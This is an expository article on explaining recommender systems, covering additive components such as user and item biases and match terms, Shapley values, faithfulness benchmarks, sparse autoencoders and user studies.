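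A recommender without an interaction between user and item would give everyone the same ranking. Ordinary Shapley values spread this interaction over the inputs, which obscures the component that makes recommendations personal. In many other applications, spreading interactions this way loses little. Bordt and von Luxburg compared additive models without interactions to boosted trees, random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers on four tabular datasets, and the additive models did fairly well.

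The theorems describe exact Shapley values, which require the model's average output for every subset of inputs. A viewing history of 95 films, about the average in one version of MovieLens 1M, has roughly 4 × 10²⁸ subsets, so software estimates the values from samples. In a simple test by Bordt and von Luxburg, the default version of the popular program Kernel SHAP reproduced one curve of an additive model almost perfectly. Interactions among more inputs are harder to estimate. When Bordt and von Luxburg estimated all the interactions of artificial functions, they could measure a three-way interaction precisely with enough samples. They could detect a seven-way interaction but not measure it precisely, even with a million samples. Small samples also produced simple effects that did not exist.

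### Any completed table has the same parts

An engineer can compute biases, community effects and match terms from a finished model without sampling subsets. Once the model has predicted a rating for every pair of user and item, the averages that split the four-by-four table will also split this one. *Orthogonal Inductive Matrix Completion* proves that a table has only one such split, and the proof doesn't depend on where the table came from. So if a neural network predicted the sixteen ratings in the small example, its components would be identical to those of an OMIC model with the same predictions. With averages over communities, the engineer can also compute all nine blocks of BOMIC+.

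In biased matrix factorisation, the average of a user's match terms equals the product of the user's factors and the films' average factors, so one multiplication per user replaces thousands of predictions. For a neural network, a random sample of films is enough to estimate a user's average prediction. If a user's predicted ratings have a standard deviation of 0.6 stars, the average over 400 films has a standard error of 0.03 stars.

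The resulting sum matches the neural network's predictions as closely as OMIC's sum matches OMIC's own, although the network may contain nothing that computes a user bias. "This user's predicted ratings are half a star above average" accurately describes the network's output, but not the steps inside the network. The average also still includes predictions for films that the user will never watch. In a recommender that responds to every click, the table changes constantly, so a split describes the model only at one moment.

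### What training with the parts adds

The OMIC paper argues that its components are better because each has its own penalty during training, whereas a split of an ordinary model is merely "collected as a statistic after applying a standard matrix completion method". The argument must be that training with separate components produces a better table, since the later split is no less exact.

For example, suppose the four users differ only in generosity, so A and C give every film 3.5 and B and D give every film 2.5. An engineer subtracts the global bias of 3 and applies SoftImpute, the standard method with a single penalty, to the remaining table, which has one singular value, 2. A penalty of 1.2 reduces it to 0.8, which shrinks A's user bias from 0.5 to 0.2. Splitting the predictions afterwards correctly gives 0.2, because that is the bias left in the model's predictions. BOMIC with no penalty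 on the biases keeps the 0.5 and can still apply a penalty of 1.2 to the match term.

In their simulations, Ledent, Alves and Kloft mixed a table made purely of biases with a table free of them, in varying proportions, and hid most of the entries. They compared BOMIC with plain SoftImpute, whose predictions they split afterwards, and with SoftImpute applied to the residuals of biases fitted beforehand. They ran 50 trials for each setting. BOMIC had lower errors than both alternatives in the predicted ratings and in the user and item biases. Its advantage in the biases was especially clear when the known ratings were selected unevenly to mislead a simple bias estimate. For the global bias, it did about as well as plain SoftImpute.

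BOMIC and plain SoftImpute split their tables using the same arithmetic, so BOMIC's more accurate biases must come from its more accurate table. However, the simulated data had exactly the structure that BOMIC assumes. On five real datasets, whose true biases are unknown, BOMIC's RMSE was 2 to 10 per cent lower than SoftImpute's.

These results support separate penalties more than they support orthogonality during training. Biased matrix factorisation can also penalise biases and factors differently, and an engineer can move any leftover biases out of its match term after training. The OMIC experiments don't include a model that does both. If a well-tuned biased matrix factorisation predicted as well as OMIC, splitting it afterwards would give the same kind of components without the orthogonality constraints.

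### Explaining the match itself

None of these splits explains why A likes P. An explanation of that has to use inputs a reader can understand, and post-hoc methods let the engineer choose those inputs.

Some recommenders compute a user's factors by adding up one vector for each film the user has watched. The match term is then also a sum, with one product for each of those films, so the system can calculate exactly how much each film contributed. Interventional Shapley values would give the same contributions, up to the choice of baseline. More complex recommenders don't simply add up the effects of past films, so their explanations have to be estimates.

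Another approach translates the latent factors into known properties of the films. Datta, Kovaleva and colleagues (2017), in *Latent Factor Interpretations for Collaborative Filtering*, trained a matrix factorisation on 20 million MovieLens ratings. For each latent factor, they trained a small model to predict a film's value from its genre, director, keywords and similar data. Their "shadow model" keeps the users' factors but replaces the films' factors with these predictions. To explain a recommendation, they replace one property at a time with a random value and measure the average change in the shadow model's predicted rating.

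The explanation describes the original recommender only as far as the shadow model agrees with it, so Datta and colleagues measured how closely the shadow model matched both the ratings and the factors. Decision trees did better than linear models on both. They also simulated users with known preferences and scored from 0 to 1 how well the explanations recovered those preferences. In one setting, the explanations scored 0.75 against the true preferences and 0.51 against partly randomised ones. In another, the scores were 0.22 and 0.19, a difference that could be due to chance. When they built a factorisation by hand from the simulated preferences, the method recovered those preferences perfectly. Some of the errors may therefore have come from the recommender, which had not learned what its users liked, so even a faithful explanation of it would describe the wrong preferences.

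Mozolewski, Zych and colleagues, in *Explainable Next-Purchase Recommendations*, link factors to genres more directly. They trained a recommender with 19 latent factors, matching the number of genre labels in MovieLens 100K, and calculated the correlation of every factor with every genre. An algorithm then paired each factor with a different genre to maximize the total strength of the correlations. They use this pairing to explain the system to a business, and for individual users they compute Shapley values by genre. Every factor gets a different label, however weak the correlation, so if two factors both mostly reflect drama, one of them must be labelled with another genre.

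A third approach changes the training data and retrains the model. Salmeron and Arévalo (2026), in *Spectral Biclustering-Driven Scalability for Post-Hoc Explainability in Recommender Systems*, use the ratings table to sort users and items into groups. They delete all ratings that one group of users gave to one group of items, retrain, and measure the change in accuracy per deleted rating. Deleting one user or film at a time from MovieLens 100K would take 2,625 retrainings. With 12 user groups and 12 film groups, the whole procedure takes 168.

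They find that recommendations at the top of a list often depend more on particular blocks than lower ones do, and that some blocks make the recommendations worse. They caution that the results depend on how the algorithm forms the groups, and that dividing by the number of ratings can favour small blocks.

OMIC's community effects also describe pairs of groups, but they show how a finished model's prediction divides, whereas deleting data shows what the model would have learned without it. Suppose an engineer deletes the four ratings that community 1 gave to genre 1 in the small table. Simple biases then fit the remaining twelve ratings exactly, and the prediction for A and P falls by 2.5 stars to 2.5, although the community effect is only 0.5. The drop is larger because the deleted ratings included A's own 5 for P and much of the evidence that A is generous.

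Salmeron and Arévalo argue that LIME and SHAP (software that estimates Shapley values) fit collaborative filtering poorly, because its inputs are often a sparse table without meaningful features. This is fair for a model that looks up each user by an identity number. It applies less to models that take a viewing history as input, since each film has a name.

### Testing an explanation by removing what it names

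If an explanation names the films that led to a recommendation, removing those films from the user's history should make the recommendation disappear. Most of the recent tests of faithfulness, which recommender researchers also call fidelity, use this idea.

*From Top-1 to Top-K* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) applied it to eleven explanation methods, six recommenders and three datasets. One test removes a user's history in ten equal steps and counts the steps after which the recommended item is still in the top three. The count should be low when the most important items are removed first and high when the least important are removed first. The table shows the results for matrix factorisation. LIME-RS is a version of LIME for recommenders, and ACCENT estimates how the model would change without particular training data. LXR trains a second network to find the items whose removal has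 the largest effect.

| Method | Amazon Fashion, most important first | Amazon Fashion, least important first | MovieLens 1M, most important first | MovieLens 1M, least important first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME-RS | 14.7% | 15.0% | 15.1% | 60.0% |
| SHAP | 13.1% | 15.8% | 18.1% | 49.8% |
| ACCENT | 14.9% | 14.5% | 18.9% | 54.5% |
| LXR | 11.6% | 18.1% | 13.3% | 49.6% |

On MovieLens, all four methods clearly separate important films from unimportant ones. On Amazon, where the average user has about five purchases, reversing LIME-RS's importance ranking makes almost no difference, and ACCENT's ranking is slightly worse than its reverse. A method that works for users with long histories can therefore be almost uninformative for users with short ones.

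*Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration* (Barkan, Schein and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on three recommenders, matrix factorisation and two neural networks (a variational autoencoder and neural collaborative filtering). The paper's own method, SPINRec, starts from another real user's history and gradually changes it into the target user's history, adding up how much each item changes the score. It repeats this from about ten starting points. These are the results for MovieLens 1M, where a lower number means that the recommended film left the top five sooner.

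| Method | Matrix factorisation | Variational autoencoder | Neural collaborative filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the recommended film | 0.646 | 0.412 | 0.263 |
| SHAP4Rec | 0.812 | 0.602 | 0.501 |
| LIME-RS | 0.644 | 0.502 | 0.291 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.431 | 0.340 | 0.210 |
| LXR | 0.457 | 0.348 | 0.249 |
| SPINRec | 0.410 | 0.189 | 0.185 |

SHAP4Rec did worse on all three recommenders than listing the past films most similar to the recommended one, and LIME-RS did worse on the two neural networks. DeepSHAP also approximates Shapley values and did much better, so Shapley values aren't necessarily the problem. SHAP4Rec sorts the data into ten clusters to save time, and probably loses much of the detail as a result. Readers can therefore infer little about how faithful an explanation is from knowing only that an engineer used "SHAP".

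SPINRec has an advantage in this comparison because it generates candidate explanations from multiple starting points and keeps the one that scores best on a faithfulness measure. Without the multiple starting points, it scored 0.418, 0.236 and 0.211, so most of its lead over LIME-RS and SHAP4Rec doesn't come from this selection.

The results for short explanations are less encouraging. After Barkan and colleagues removed the four films that SPINRec ranked highest, the recommended film stayed in the top five 91 per cent of the time with matrix factorisation and 64 per cent with neural collaborative filtering. On Yahoo's music data, where histories are much shorter, the figure for matrix factorisation was 46 per cent. An explanation such as "because you watched these four films" can therefore name the most influential films and still leave out most of the reason. Nguyen and colleagues found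 the same trade-off on MovieLens. Removing the films chosen by LXR pushed the recommended film out of the top three in 81 per cent of cases, but this took 11 films on average. With ACCENT, one film was removed and the success rate was 18 per cent.

### How far to trust the tests

Removing films can produce a history unlike any in the recommender's training data, and that alone may change its output. *A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution in Sequential Recommendation* (Pandey, Katariya and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by using two copies of each recommender. The first is trained on complete histories and supplies the attributions. The second is trained on histories with 5 per cent of the items missing at random, so that it is used to gaps, and the researchers use it to measure the effect of each removal. They sort a user's past items into 20 groups by attributed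 importance, remove one group at a time, and calculate the correlation between importance and the remaining predicted probability, where −1 is a perfect score.

Their benchmark also includes TimeSliver, a model that supplies its own attributions, and comes closest among these studies to directly comparing built-in and post-hoc explanations. The post-hoc methods in the table explain a convolutional network. The KuaiRand dataset contains viewing histories from a short-video service.

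| Method | KuaiRand, 100 videos | KuaiRand, 1,000 videos | MovieLens 1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients (post-hoc) | −0.972 | −0.908 | −0.952 |
| GradientSHAP (post-hoc) | −0.986 | −0.940 | −0.792 |
| Kernel SHAP (post-hoc) | −0.978 | −0.823 | −0.867 |
| LIME (post-hoc) | −0.582 | −0.224 | −0.897 |
| TimeSliver (built-in) | −0.961 | −0.888 | −0.841 |

TimeSliver is about as faithful as the better post-hoc methods, though Integrated Gradients is more faithful on all three datasets. A model's attention weights, which engineers sometimes present as an explanation, were much less reliable. For one Transformer on KuaiRand, the correlation was +0.930, so the videos with the highest attention tended to matter least.

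These correlations use averages over many users, so they can be strong even if the explanations for individual users are poor. The method also assumes that the two copies rely on the same items, which their separate training doesn't guarantee.

Some tests are partly circular. *FairFRESH* (2026), which describes a household food recommender, computes Shapley values for five parts of the system, including taste and the contents of the pantry. These values have a correlation of 0.763 with the loss from removing each part. But a part's Shapley value is already an average of the losses from removing it from different combinations of parts, including the complete system. *FairFRESH* notes that the test removes parts in the same way as the calculation, so the result shows agreement with that procedure, not faithfulness in a stronger causal sense.

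Explanations made afterwards can be checked more strictly when the model's structure is known. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) does this outside recommendation, with a transparent model that predicts heart disease and gives exact importances for its inputs. Kernel SHAP's ranking of the inputs had a rank correlation of 0.724 with the exact ranking when it used 25 samples, and 0.870 with 500. LIME's correlation stayed at about 0.63 however many samples it used. About six of LIME's ten strongest inputs were among the true ten (an overlap of 0.45).

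The components of an additive recommender don't need to be estimated in this way. Removing a match term of 0.5 from the sum lowers the prediction by exactly 0.5, so the component necessarily passes a removal test. The test would not show whether "match" is the right name for it. None of the three recommender benchmarks includes OMIC or GAMMLI. The benchmarks' tests remove items from a user's history, and the components of these two models are not defined by those items.

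### The case for explaining afterwards

Post-hoc methods let a service keep its most accurate recommender. In the benchmark by Pandey and colleagues, TimeSliver matched the convolutional network on the shorter KuaiRand histories, where both had an AUC of 0.758. On MovieLens, its ranking score was 0.367, which was below the convolutional network's 0.411 and 15 per cent below the best Transformer's 0.431. TimeSliver has 26,000 parameters, compared with the Transformer's 748,000, so its additive design doesn't account for the whole gap. But a service that already runs the larger model would have to replace it to get built-in explanations.

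An engineer can also use the same finished model to list the past purchases behind a recommendation for a customer, translate latent factors into genres for a manager, and look for training data that harms accuracy. An additive model's components are fixed before training, and adding a new one means training the model again. Rebuilding the recommender as a short sum may not be realistic for a service such as LinkedIn, which has moved to a large language model that reads profiles as text.

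Explaining a standard recommender afterwards is flexible, but the engineer has to choose a baseline, a way of removing inputs and an approximation. DeepSHAP and SHAP4Rec show how much the approximation alone can matter. Methods that explain recommenders based on the whole network of users and items can also become unwieldy. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, two of these methods had to change tens of thousands of interactions to explain recommendations on the larger datasets, and another ran out of memory.

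An engineer can avoid most of these choices for user biases, item biases and community effects by splitting the finished model's predictions into averages, which requires choosing only the weights. Approximate methods are then needed only for the match term. They should explain that term rather than the whole score, because otherwise they will credit past films with some of the effect of the user's generosity or the item's general appeal.

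## Can a component be read as the reason for an individual prediction?

In the four-by-four table, A's predicted rating of 5 for P includes a match term of +0.5. Calling this term a reason for the prediction could mean any of five things, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Claim about A's match term for P | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Together with the other terms, it adds up to 5 | Arithmetic |
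| Without it, the prediction would be 4.5 | Running the model without the term |
| It measures A's particular liking for P | Data from outside the model, such as an experiment |
| Refitting the model would give about the same value | Retraining on similar data |
| A reader can make use of it | Studies with people |

Every term in an additive model passes the arithmetic and removal tests, as long as nobody adjusts the total afterwards. But a term that passes both can still be mislabelled, change with every refit or mean nothing to a reader.

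### What makes an explanation faithful?

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a prediction. They separate this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so researchers use indirect tests, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes the validation of faithfulness as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg find three assumptions behind the usual tests:

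- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent.

The assumption of independent contributions holds for the terms of a sum but not for the user and the item, because the match term depends on both.

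Under the assumption about equal predictions, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that always make the same predictions. Reading A's user bias from the parameters of a matrix factorisation fails this test, since the bias can be 0.5 or 0 without changing any prediction. Averaging the completed table passes, because the averages depend only on the predictions. The assumption is questionable, though, since a neural network and OMIC could fill the table with identical numbers by very different steps. The averages are enough for a user who wants to know how recommendations differ between films, but not for an engineer looking for a fault in the network.

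*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a paper on language models that draws on an argument by Lipton, proposes a more practical standard, that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. If an observer knows only that the model predicts 5 for A and P, 5 is a natural guess for A and Q. The components of the first prediction allow a better guess, because A's user bias and the community effect also apply to Q. They give 3 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 4, and Q's item bias of −0.5 lowers this to 3.5. The model predicts 3. The remaining error is A's match term for Q, which the observer couldn't have worked out from the match term of +0.5 for P.

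*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) calls a claim directly verifiable if running the model can show whether it is true. One example is "Without the match term, the prediction is 4.5." Another is "A's predicted ratings average half a star above the overall average," although checking it takes many runs. "A is a generous person" can't be checked this way because it describes A rather than the model. To support a label like "generosity" or "quality", researchers need data such as ratings of randomly assigned items.

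### When removal tests disagree

Tests that remove the inputs an explanation names, as the recommender benchmarks did, come in several versions. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare three common measures:

- Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change in score that the explanation implies and the actual change, over a chosen set of changes to the input. Lower is better.
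- Sufficiency is the drop in score when only the named inputs remain. Lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness is the drop in score when the named inputs are removed. Higher is better.

Any two of these measures can provably rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. For example, suppose a recommender adds 1 point if a user has watched both earlier parts of a trilogy and 0.6 if they have watched another film by the same director. A user who has seen all three films gets 1.6 points.

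| Film named in the explanation | Score without it | Comprehensiveness | Score with it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First part of the trilogy | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.6 |
| The director's other film | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Removing the first part of the trilogy lowers the prediction by a full point, so it ranks above the director's other film on comprehensiveness. But it ranks below that film on sufficiency, because it adds nothing to the prediction on its own.

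This conflict can't arise when an explanation lists terms of a sum. Comprehensiveness is the total of the listed terms and sufficiency is the total of the others. The two always add up to the same number, so an explanation that does better on one also does better on the other. If the explanation gives the exact value of every term, its infidelity is zero, because removing any group of terms changes the score by their sum. The conflict returns when an explanation has to list past films or other inputs that act in combination.

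Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice of measure depends on what the explanation is supposed to show, which comparisons are relevant to that, and how to combine the results. Their case study concerns American lenders, who must tell rejected applicants the "principal reasons" for the decision. Recommender users more often want to know why one item appeared instead of another.

### The alternative changes the reason

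P comes first in A's ranking, but the reason depends on which film P displaced.

| P compared with | Difference in A's predicted rating | From item bias | From community effect | From match term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| R | 1.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| S | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The global bias and A's user bias cancel in every comparison. The community effect accounts for most of P's lead over R but none of its lead over Q, which is in the same genre as P.

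A service deciding whom to notify about P compares users instead. A's predicted rating for P is 2 stars higher than B's. One star comes from A's higher user bias, meaning that A rates more generously, and the other comes from the match term. A's user bias doesn't affect how items rank for A, but it accounts for half the difference between A and B.

Explanations of a ranking are also less sensitive to some conventions. Giving genre 1 more weight lowered A's community effect by 0.3 for both items, from 0.5 to 0.2 for P and from −0.5 to −0.8 for R, so the effect still accounts for 1.0 of P's lead over R. Changing the users' weights does change the explanation. If community 1 had four fifths of the weight, P's item bias would be 0.6 higher than R's, and the community effect would account for only 0.4 of the lead.

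P stays at the top of A's list whichever single component an engineer removes, so none of them is necessary on its own for the recommendation, although four of them each add half a star to the score. Without the community effect, for instance, P gets 4.5 and R gets 4. If the engineer removes both the community effect and the match term, P and R tie at 4.

A large component can therefore be unimportant. The global bias, at 3 stars, is by far the largest, but it is the same for every item and so never affects a ranking. A component that varies between items may still be noise. The factors that Andreou and Sirivianos fitted to shuffled Community Notes ratings were noise, and part of GAMMLI's latent share may be too. Comparing the error on held-out ratings with and without a component is a better guide to how much it contributes than its size.

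### One point on the log-odds scale

Models of clicks or purchases usually add their components on the log-odds scale. The effect of a +1 component on the probability then depends on what the probability was before that component was added.

| Probability before | Probability after adding +1 | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5% | 7.5 |
| 50% | 73% | 23 |
| 95% | 98% | 3 |

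If a shop tells a customer that a component "raised the chance of a purchase by 23 points", that is true only if the prediction started at 50 per cent.

When components are converted to percentage points, the share each one gets also depends on the order in which they are counted. Two components of +1 raise a probability of 50 per cent to 73 per cent and then to 88 per cent. The first one counted gets 23 points and the second gets 15, although they are equal in the model. Averaging over the two orders, as Shapley values do, gives 19 points each, but each share then depends on the size of the other component. The shop could instead report a comparison, such as "without this component, the chance would be 73 per cent instead of 88". Ranking items is simpler, because their order is the same on both scales.

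### Is it better to build an interpretable model?

According to Jacovi and Goldberg, Rudin argued in 2018 for using inherently interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. Such models are supposed to give more faithful explanations by design. Pan, Wei and Zhu (2026) make a similar case for recommenders in *A Logical-Rule Autoencoder for Interpretable Recommendations*, because an explanation that approximates a black box may not reflect how it actually makes decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg expect any approximation to be wrong for some inputs, because it loses information about the original model.

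They also warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone tests it. Researchers considered attention weights, which determine how much a neural network draws on each part of its input, inherently interpretable until later work cast doubt on their faithfulness. Additive components have a stronger claim to faithfulness because they add up to the whole prediction. But a component can pass the removal test without being interpretable, as a match term computed from 200 unlabelled factors does.

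Rudin's argument seems strongest for the match term, because averaging a black box's predictions already gives the other components exactly. Explaining the match afterwards usually requires an approximation, which a model avoids if it computes the match from named parts.

Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no property, and ask how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or group of inputs. This approach suits recommenders because post-hoc explanations were much more reliable for long histories than for short ones.

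### Opening the match term

Labeling a term "match" is not enough by itself to explain a prediction, but some models are designed so that the parts of that term have names. One method described earlier represents each user as a mixture of typical users, or prototypes. EviSnap uses written reviews to learn how much users like particular concepts. TEASER, a model by De Pauw and colleagues, has latent features that correspond to known properties of the items. All three restrict how the recommender can represent tastes.

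Since 2025, researchers have also used sparse autoencoders to look for nameable parts in existing recommenders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts a vector of latent factors into a combination of learned features, only a few of which are active at once, and then reconstructs the vector from them. Engineers name each feature by looking at the items or users that activate it most, often with a language model's help.

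If the recommender multiplies user and item factors, and the reconstruction is linear, then the match term becomes

match term = sum over features of (feature's activation for the item × user's liking for the feature) + remainder

A match term of 0.5 might consist of +0.7 for science fiction, −0.3 for romance and +0.1 that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. The parts add up to the original prediction only if the explanation includes this remainder.

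In *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems*, Arviv, Elisha and colleagues (2025) trained such autoencoders for a matrix factorisation and a neural recommender. They penalised errors in the reconstructed predictions as well as in the factors. To test the names, they calculated what share of the films that most strongly activated a feature belonged to the genre it was named after. These are the shares among the top 50 films on MovieLens 1M.

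| Feature | Matrix factorisation | Neural recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Horror | 100% | 96% |
| Comedy | 100% | 66% |
| Children's | 88% | 98% |
| Action | 60% | No such feature |
| Crime | 52% | 48% |
| Animation | 48% | 76% |

The recommenders learned these genres from viewing behaviour alone. But the test covers only the films with the highest activations, so it doesn't show how well the name fits a film that activates the feature weakly.

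Arviv and colleagues also found a feature that responds to popular items. In their matrix factorisation, the score is just the product of the factors, so this feature probably acts partly as an item bias. Someone who explained the whole product as personal taste would be partly describing popularity. Engineers should therefore remove the biases from the predictions before looking for features in the match. Putting more weight on preserving the predictions made the reconstructed recommendation lists more accurate, but the features were most coherent at an intermediate weight.

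In *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a sparse autoencoder could recover known shopper types from a recommender's factors. They created 100,000 artificial shoppers, each a mixture of two to six of 75 types, such as "dog lover" and "new parent", and had a language model write their purchase histories. They trained the recommender on these histories, and the autoencoder recovered 73 of the 75 types.

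The autoencoder was less accurate at estimating how much of each type a shopper was, and an explanation for one person depends on those amounts. The average similarity between the recovered and true mixtures was 0.58, where 1 is perfect. The best linear method that had access to the true mixtures reached 0.78. The autoencoder also tended to split one type over several features, so one strong taste can look like several weak reasons unless those features are merged. In an experiment with simpler factors, merging similar features raised their typical correlation with the true types from about 0.35 to 0.70.

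Korznikov and colleagues found that autoencoders with random features can do as well as fully trained ones in language models. Kozaczuk and colleagues ran a similar check, and the random version did as well only when there were far more features than latent factors. On MovieLens, they used the features to find audiences that fit a written description, and the autoencoder ranked users about as well as K-means, a standard way of grouping similar users. They didn't test explanations of single recommendations.

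A more direct test of a feature's name is to change the feature and see how the recommendations change. *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models* (2025) reports that the effects consistently matched the names. In *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, the effects were in the expected direction but very small. Six features of a fashion recommender responded to women's products, which made up 53 per cent of recommendations for 50 users. Multiplying the six features by 1.5 raised the share to 54 per cent, and halving them lowered it to 52 per cent. The names may be right, but the features explain little of why women's products make up more than half of the recommendations.

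In *From Knots to Knobs* (2026), Spišák, Peška and colleagues put a sparse autoencoder inside two recommenders and named its features after tags that viewers had given to films. In one recommender, boosting the "love story" feature for a fan of classic Hollywood films brought up *Titanic*, *Casablanca* and *The Sound of Music*. In the other, boosting the feature that best represented a tag had no useful effect, because many tags shared the same features. Choosing features in a different way helped only partly.

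They also measured how much is lost by keeping an explanation short. The first recommender kept 95 per cent of its recall with 32 active features per user, and 87 per cent of its ranking quality with eight. Even a list of 32 named features, far more than anyone is likely to read, doesn't fully reproduce the recommender.

### Near-equal models, different reasons

Refitting a model may change the reasons we read from its components while hardly changing its accuracy. In an earlier example, a model that used a substitute for one of the correct inputs was almost as accurate as one that used them all. Each model's components would add up exactly to its predictions, so the arithmetic and removal tests can't be used to choose between them.

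*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* measures this kind of instability for locally additive models, which can give a feature several curves, depending on the values of other features. It compares models fitted to five overlapping parts of each of 24 datasets. For 71 per cent of the 376 features, all five versions used the same features to decide which curve applies. For the rest, at least one version differed, so someone reading that version would have reached a different conclusion about which features interact.

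An engineer can deal with this by reporting a range over several good models, or by reporting only what is the same in all of them. In the two-by-two example with no film in common, the engineer can safely say that user 1's generosity and the film's quality together add 0.9, but any division of that 0.9 between the two is arbitrary.

Ambiguity also allows manipulation. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an experiment in which Wiegreffe and Pinter trained models to imitate another model's predictions while producing different explanations. A company could likewise choose, from several accurate models, the one that gives the most acceptable reasons. Shanklin and colleagues note that when post-hoc explanations are ambiguous, providers can select ones that are hard to contest in legal settings.

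### Do people understand the terms?

A useful explanation may still be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it, because sensible-looking explanations would signal correct answers, but the highlights would not reflect how the system works. User studies test whether people can use an explanation, so researchers have to test its faithfulness separately.

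In *Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems*, Radensky, Downey and colleagues (2021) studied Semantic Sanity, which recommends computer science papers. It uses a linear model, so each term (a word or pair of words) in a paper adds its own amount to the score. A global explanation showed the 80 terms most important to the user's feed, and a local explanation showed two to four terms behind a single recommendation.

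The local explanations didn't always show the largest contributions, because the designers added some randomness. Users could adjust the recommender only through the terms they saw, and the largest contributions often come from the same few terms, so random variation gave users more to adjust. The explanation of an exactly additive model can therefore be inexact if its designers also want people to use it to control the recommender.

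In the main exploratory study, 15 researchers used the local and global explanations in turn, and another 15 used both together. Those who used both together felt more able to explain how the system should change to give more relevant papers. They also wanted less variety in the local terms than people who had only local explanations. Neither result remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Nine of the 30 participants said they forgot the local explanations or rarely used them, though the page design may have contributed.

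In a controlled study, another 30 researchers tried to spot irrelevant recommendations and predict which relevant paper the system would rank too low. The type of explanation made no significant difference to their accuracy. On one of two topics, people with both explanations took longer, but a follow-up study didn't confirm the differences. The explanations may have added little because computer scientists can often judge a paper from its title. Every condition included some explanation, so the studies can't show whether these explanations were better than none.

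*Interpretability-by-Design* includes a test of how well people read interactions. Twenty-five participants answered questions about how the hour affects bicycle hire. They got 54 per cent right with separate curves for working days and days off, and 34 per cent right with one main curve and several heatmaps of interactions. Those who described themselves as advanced or expert in machine learning scored 65 and 31 per cent. The order of the two formats didn't vary properly between participants, so practice may explain part of the gap. Still, even the participants who knew the field answered most questions wrong when using heatmaps, which are the usual way to display a manifest interaction like GAMMLI's.

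### Other interpretable forms

The separate curves in that test come from a locally additive model. At 8 am, the hour adds 246 bicycle rentals on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off. In such a model, each feature makes a single contribution to a prediction, whereas there is no unique way to divide a two-feature interaction between its features.

This clarity depends partly on a convention about which component an effect is assigned to. In the four-by-four table, a locally additive model could give genre 1 an effect of +0.5 for community 1 and −0.5 for community 2, which attributes the whole community effect to the genre. It could also let the community's curve depend on the genre, which attributes the effect to the community. The training procedure keeps whichever version better reproduces a reference model and drops the other if it adds almost nothing. A single curve can also leave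 out part of a change in the prediction. Moving from 6 am to 7 am also switches the curves for temperature and year, which adds between 36 and 334 rentals that aren't in the hour's own curve.

The locally additive models were never clearly less accurate than a plain GAM on the 24 datasets. A model with two-feature interactions was more accurate on eleven of the datasets and less accurate on one.

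Some effects are easier to describe as products than as sums. Suppose a hire scheme rents 200 bicycles at 8 am in dry weather and 40 at midnight, and rain halves both numbers. An additive model needs an interaction between rain and hour, because rain reduces rentals by 100 in the morning and by 20 at night. In a product, rain is a factor of 0.5 at any hour. *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (Liu and Hiabu, 2026) builds predictions from such products. Each prediction is a sum of stages, and each stage is one product minus another, with a positive factor for every feature. The paper reports that the model is competitive with black boxes on regression benchmarks.

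Liu and Hiabu use products partly because a Shapley value of zero can hide a main effect and an interaction that cancel, as it did for B and Q. When all factors are positive, a larger factor always makes its own product larger. But if a feature has the same factor in both products of a stage, doubling that factor doubles the difference between them, which can be positive or negative, so a reader needs to know the other features' factors to tell whether the change raises or lowers the prediction. Liu and Hiabu also acknowledge that some ambiguity remains when the data don't cover all combinations of features.

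Pan and colleagues replace latent factors with logical rules about what a user has watched. In their example, two rules lead to a recommendation of *The Green Mile*:

- If the user has watched *The Shawshank Redemption*, *Schindler's List* and *Forrest Gump*, add 0.87.
- If the user has watched any of *The Shawshank Redemption*, *The Godfather*, *Schindler's List* and *Goodfellas*, add 0.72.

The score is still a sum, but each term depends on a condition that a reader can check. Leaving other rules aside, a user who has watched *The Shawshank Redemption*, *Schindler's List* and *Forrest Gump* gets 1.59. Without *Forrest Gump*, only the second rule applies and the score is 0.72. Without *The Shawshank Redemption* instead, the score is also 0.72, because *Schindler's List* still satisfies the second rule. A list with one fixed contribution per film couldn't show how the effect of one film depends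 on the others.

On MovieLens 1M, the rule model had a ranking score of 0.3263, compared with 0.3227 for the best of three standard recommenders and 0.3058 for matrix factorisation. Its accuracy peaked at 2,000 rules, which is too many to read through, though only some apply to a given user and item. Pan and colleagues report no test with users.

Rules can mislead readers too. In another of their examples, a rule adds 0.82 if the user has watched item 5, 23 or 47, or has not watched item 12. On MovieLens 1M, the average user has rated under 5 per cent of the films, so most people satisfy a rule like this because they haven't watched item 12. The rule therefore adds the same 0.82 for nearly everyone, much as an item bias would, even though it reads like a statement about personal taste.
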